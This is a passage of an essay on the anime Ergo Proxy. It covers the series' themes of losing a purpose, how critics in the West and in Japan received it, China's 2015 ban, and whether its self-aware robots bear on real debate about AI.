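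Daly offers no statement from Murase or Satō to support the allegory, and domed cities were common in science fiction long before the crash. Romdeau is also an odd way to depict a speculative boom, since its rulers plan everything down to the number of births. The parallel with work is more convincing. Daly quotes the anthropologist Anne Allison on how losing a job can completely absorb people who had put their whole selves into it. Something similar happens to Daedalus and Iggy when they lose the tasks they exist for.

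### Losing a purpose

Existentialist philosophers hold that nobody is born with a purpose and that people have to make their own. Romdeau tries to make this unnecessary by assigning a purpose to each person and each AutoReiv. The A.V. Club extends the point to the Proxies, who believed they were looking after the people who would repopulate the Earth, then discovered this was a lie. Robots, people and Proxies all lose the reason they were given for existing, and most of them despair. Roe thinks the theme comes across best through the infected robots and less well when the characters discuss it directly.

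Kuroda finds the clearest statement of it in Creed. In episode 18 the statues put Creed on trial for launching Rapture, a nuclear missile that appears to have destroyed Mosk. He accuses the Regent of having sought a god who betrayed him, and says people must become beings who do not need a god. Kuroda compares his resolve to Nietzsche's account of life after the loss of God and to Albert Camus's essay on Sisyphus, who makes an endless, useless labour his reason to live. Three episodes later Creed is calling for the destruction of every AutoReiv. His freedom from the purpose the city gave him did not lead him to choose a better one.

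The three travellers do better. The A.V. Club points out that Re-l refuses to die with her city, Vincent survives the sunlight that should have killed him, and Pino outlives the family she was made to comfort.

### The rescue

If the Creators did intend infected robots to finish off stragglers, Pino and Kristeva do the opposite when they rescue Re-l. The scene is also the best evidence for Daly's claim that the hierarchy breaks down. Re-l, who silences a robot at the start of the series because his chatter annoys her, lets go of a broken walkway at the end because she trusts a robot's voice.

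Still, the hierarchy ends mainly because the city collapses. Nobody in Romdeau votes to free the AutoReivs or learns to live without servants. TV Tropes lists only four certain survivors, who may well treat each other as equals, but they are refugees on a small ship and have never had to run a city.

The A.V. Club interprets Re-l's jump as a leap of faith in her fellow rejects, who have no god or given purpose left to trust. This reading fits her words "I believe" and explains why a human, a Proxy and a robot belong together at the end, but it explains less about how they got there. All three have lost a purpose, but Re-l once owned a robot and could give him orders, while Pino's owners could replace her with a baby. Daly takes this difference into account.

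Kristeva fits neither interpretation neatly. She has told Pino about following one's own will, but she is looking after the girl because Creed wanted her to. She may have made his wish her own, or she may still be carrying out his order after his death.

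## How was the series received, and does it figure in debate about AI?

Critics outside Japan mostly liked *Ergo Proxy*. They admired its look and ambition but complained about a slow middle and too many references to philosophers. The self-aware robots attracted many of them, but those who wrote about the complete series usually concluded that it was mainly about how humans and machines cope with losing a purpose.

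### Release abroad

Some foreign fans saw the series before any company sold it to them, through fansubs, which are copies that amateurs subtitle and share. UK Anime Network (2007) recalls the hype among these viewers in early 2006. Geneon released the series in the United States on six DVDs, beginning on 21 November 2006. Madman Entertainment followed in Australia and New Zealand in March 2007, and MVM Films in Britain that August. Fuse in the United States, ABC2 in Australia and G4techTV in Canada showed the English version during 2007.

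Geneon's American arm then collapsed, and many of its titles went out of print. Funimation began distributing the series in 2008, and DVD Talk's *Ergo Proxy: Box Set* thanks the company for reviving shows that fans had thought lost. Funimation later acquired the full licence and released a complete set in July 2012. The company has since become Crunchyroll, and in April 2026 Prime Video was offering all 23 episodes through its Crunchyroll channel. The listing showed an IMDb user rating of 7.9 out of 10.

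### Reviews of single discs

Zac Bertschy's review for Anime News Network, *Ergo Proxy DVD 1* (2006), gave the first American disc a B+. He compared the series to the dark, difficult *Serial Experiments Lain* and *Texhnolyze* but found it easier to follow. The art received his highest mark, an A. He mainly criticized the characters, especially Re-l, whose personality he called generic and detached.

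Bertschy conceded that the series was a little pretentious, but he thought its references to philosophers were part of an attempt to discuss "the implications of a man-made construct becoming self-aware". Judging from only the opening episodes, he mistook the two Proxies for "android" beasts. The mistake is easy to make that early, and it makes the story seem more about robots than it is.

Anime UK News' *Ergo Proxy Volume 1* (2007) also found the opening promising, but raised concerns about "intellectual superficiality" and the risk that a series about a dull society, which discourages thought and emotion, might become dull itself. Later reviewers raised both complaints.

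The fourth disc, which contains Iggy's death, also got a B+ from Anime News Network. In *Ergo Proxy DVD 4*, Carl Kimlinger wrote that the series had lacked human warmth, and he welcomed the time spent with the three travellers. He thought Iggy's episode raised questions about sentience and personal identity, and he praised Travis Willingham, Iggy's English voice actor, for his rapid changes of tone. He also noticed that Vincent, who is not human, ironically seems far more human by this point than he did in Romdeau.

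### Reviews of the complete series

Reviewers who judged the whole series were a little less generous. D. F. Smith gave it 7.0 out of 10 for IGN in 2008. He praised the visuals, music and voice acting, but thought the story was too complex and relied on philosophical references where it needed a stronger narrative.

Four years later, Carlo Santos (2012), in *Ergo Proxy DVD - Complete Series*, gave the subtitled version a B and the English dub a B-. He compared the series to an encyclopedia of science fiction ideas in which some entries are boring and others wander off the subject. He thought the middle episodes make so little progress that the last three have to resolve everything at once, and the finale becomes "a towering mess". He gave the animation a C. Bertschy had given the first disc an A- for animation, but noticed that the quality slipped after the first episode. Santos still concluded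 that the series accomplishes more than most anime ever try to.

DVD Talk's reviewer of *Ergo Proxy: The Complete Series* was drawn in by the idea of a virus that makes android servants self-aware, and expected something like *Blade Runner*. He ranked the opening episodes among the best in anime and admired the conclusion, but would have given up near the halfway point if he hadn't had a review to write. He called the series bloated even at 23 episodes. Roe agrees that it is overfull but thinks it needed more time, and he regrets that it never got a sequel.

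Critics disagreed most sharply about the quiz show in episode 15. Kimlinger called it the first serious stylistic misstep, a single joke that soon wears out. Santos thought it was a clever way to reveal parts of the plot. Yegulalp likes it best of the episodes that experiment with storytelling, because it starts out silly and turns horrific once the viewer realises that the answers are the history of the series' world.

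### Does the ending justify the middle?

In a twentieth-anniversary piece from February 2026, The A.V. Club responds to the charge that the series is pretentious. It calls the charge understandable from anyone who has not reached the end, but argues that the final episodes tie the digressions together, because the places the travellers visit mostly turn out to be about the search for a meaning beyond the role someone was made for. The piece also acknowledges that the series has dated, citing the angst-ridden opening song and Re-l's trench coat and bright blue eye shadow. It concedes that some of the artier episodes, such as episode 11, are repetitive and feel meaningful only in hindsight.

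Yegulalp's change of mind gives this defence some support. In his first review, he compared the series to a story by four authors locked in separate rooms. Watching it again for Ganriki, he found that the strangest episodes, including one where Vincent and Re-l swap bodies, made sense as Vincent's attempts to come to terms with what he is. He still calls the series "maddening, and pretentious", and suspects that a little more commercial pressure would have given it focus.

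The defence is effective against the complaint that the episodes don't belong together, but less so against the complaint that they are slow, since a viewer who is bored in episode 11 has to watch nine more before reaching the three that resolve the story. Santos had seen the ending too, and it was one of the things he liked least. The A.V. Club writes that Satō "actually did know what he was doing all along", which may be true of the themes. But Satō remembers the project moving too fast, with many ideas left over, which fits Santos's description of a crowded finale.

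Bertschy's defence of the series' references is convincing for Descartes and Turing, whose ideas the plot uses. It is weaker for the Regent's statues, because a viewer can follow everything the statue called Husserl does without knowing who Husserl was. Satō told the journal *Mechademia* that the team had not at first wanted to spell out Gnostic ideas, but decided to use the terms after seeing how well they fitted. The Gnostic terms, at least, were probably not put there to impress anyone. Roe objects to the statues chanting Descartes in the finale, because the way they treat people has already made the point. In *Anime Reviews*, the essayist Gwern, who often writes about AI, lists the series among anime that other people call thought-provoking but that he "found less so".

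SF Encyclopedia is favourable overall. It calls the series "successful and effective", but says that its ambition sometimes leads to ambiguity and that its film-noir style often means "black, black and more black". It also praises the lighter episodes and Pino's charm throughout. This assessment seems about right. The series is better than its reputation for pretension suggests, though its admirers sometimes treat a shared theme as if it were a well-built plot.

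### Japan

Most recorded responses to *Ergo Proxy* come from outside Japan, and it is hard to tell what Japanese viewers thought of it. The series first ran on a subscription channel, which limited its audience. Geneon sold it in Japan on nine DVDs between May 2006 and January 2007 and released a Blu-ray box in September 2012, so the company evidently still expected buyers.

Kuroda's study, a Japanese response published in the journal of Wayo Women's University, interprets the series rather than reviewing it. Kuroda numbers the episodes as *seisatsu*, "meditations", which is also the Japanese title of Descartes' *Meditations*. The study pays close attention to small images, such as the snowflake that lands on Pino's face at the end of episode 12 and runs down over her eye like a tear. Kuroda sees this as preparation for the next episode and as a hint about the delicate relation between concepts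 and the things they describe. The image also suits a story in which it is hard to tell feeling from the appearance of feeling, since Pino only looks as if she is crying here but has a real death to grieve in the next episode.

### The Chinese blacklist

On 8 June 2015 the Chinese Ministry of Culture banned 38 anime and manga titles from distribution in China, online or in print. *China Blacklists Attack on Titan, Death Note, 36 More Anime/Manga* (Ressler, 2015) lists *Ergo Proxy* among them. The ministry also fined or warned 29 companies, including some of the country's largest video sites, and shut down eight websites.

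The ministry gave reasons for the list as a whole. Xinhua's *China cracks down on violence, terror-themed comics online* (2015) quotes the ministry's phrase "severely improper content" and describes a campaign against violence and terror. According to *Eight illegal animation websites shut down, 29 businesses penalized* (2015), ministry official Liu Qiang said the main concern was protecting young people. International Business Times reports that the ministry accused the websites of showing programmes that encourage juvenile delinquency, glorify violence and include sexual content.

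None of these reports gives a reason specific to *Ergo Proxy*. Violence is a more likely reason than the story's portrayal of a government that watches its citizens and lies to them. The series has plenty of killing, and the list is full of gory horror and sex comedies, though it also includes *Psycho-Pass*, another series about a surveillance state.

Other countries relied on age ratings instead, and these varied. UK Anime Network reviewed a British release with a 12 certificate, while Anime News Network lists the 2012 American set as suitable for ages 17 and over.

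### A story about AI or about purpose?

Critics' views of the series' main theme depend partly on how much of it they had seen. Bertschy, who had one disc to review, focused on machine self-awareness. The A.V. Club, looking back over all 23 episodes, focuses on the search for meaning and treats the robot revolt as one thread among several. It sees the Creators, whom it calls "one-percenter humans", as the villains rather than the machines.

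Yegulalp gives the robots more weight but also treats them as part of a larger subject. He thinks the series is about what happens to a god's creations when the god dies, and the Cogito virus is his first example. In his reading, people are gods to their AutoReivs until infection ends the robots' obedience. The robots then leave the dome as Adam and Eve left Eden, free but unsure what comes next.

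Boliński (2026) recommends the series as a source of catharsis and solace in *Obejrzyj „Ergo Proxy”, żeby jeszcze coś poczuć* ("Watch *Ergo Proxy* to feel something again"), an October 2026 review in the Polish magazine *Krytyka Polityczna*. The review's summary describes the series as a story about looking for meaning and agency in a world that is falling apart, and neither the summary nor the headline mentions robots. Although AI is constantly in the news, both anniversary pieces recommend the series mainly for what it offers people who feel powerless.

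The two subjects are hard to separate, though, which may be why Roe finds the theme of purpose clearest in the infected robots. A robot's purpose is written into its programming, while a person can only suspect that other people have decided what his life is for. When Iggy wonders what is important to him, he is asking an ordinary human question, which his programming makes unusually clear.

Critics have placed the series in several traditions of fiction about artificial beings. Santos compares its opening to *Ghost in the Shell*, and SF Encyclopedia connects Pino with Pinocchio, the wooden puppet who becomes a real boy. The encyclopedia also traces the title of one episode, "RE-L124C41+", to Hugo Gernsback's early American science fiction novel *Ralph 124C 41+*. *Ergo Proxy* would be a poor guide to any specifically Japanese attitude to machines, since its virus draws on a French philosopher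 and its best-loved robot on an Italian puppet.

An undated article in *PSU Vanguard*, Portland State University's student newspaper, connects the series directly with real AI. It calls the Cogito virus one of the most interesting parts of the plot and asks what would separate self-aware robots from humans in the eyes of society. It argues that killing an AutoReiv feels immoral even though AutoReivs have neither flesh nor a soul, and asks what this means for a world heading towards coexistence with robots. Like Daly's thesis, the article is student work. It is evidence that the series can start a conversation about AI, but not that the series has influenced anyone who builds or regulates AI.

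The feeling the article describes is real, but it is an unreliable guide to which robots deserve protection. Iggy is likeable in the first episode, when his warmth is only a program, and a viewer who winces when Re-l switches his personality off is feeling sorry for a machine that feels nothing. The infected AutoReivs that Vincent destroys at work are self-aware, but they are much easier to watch die because they have no names and hardly any lines.
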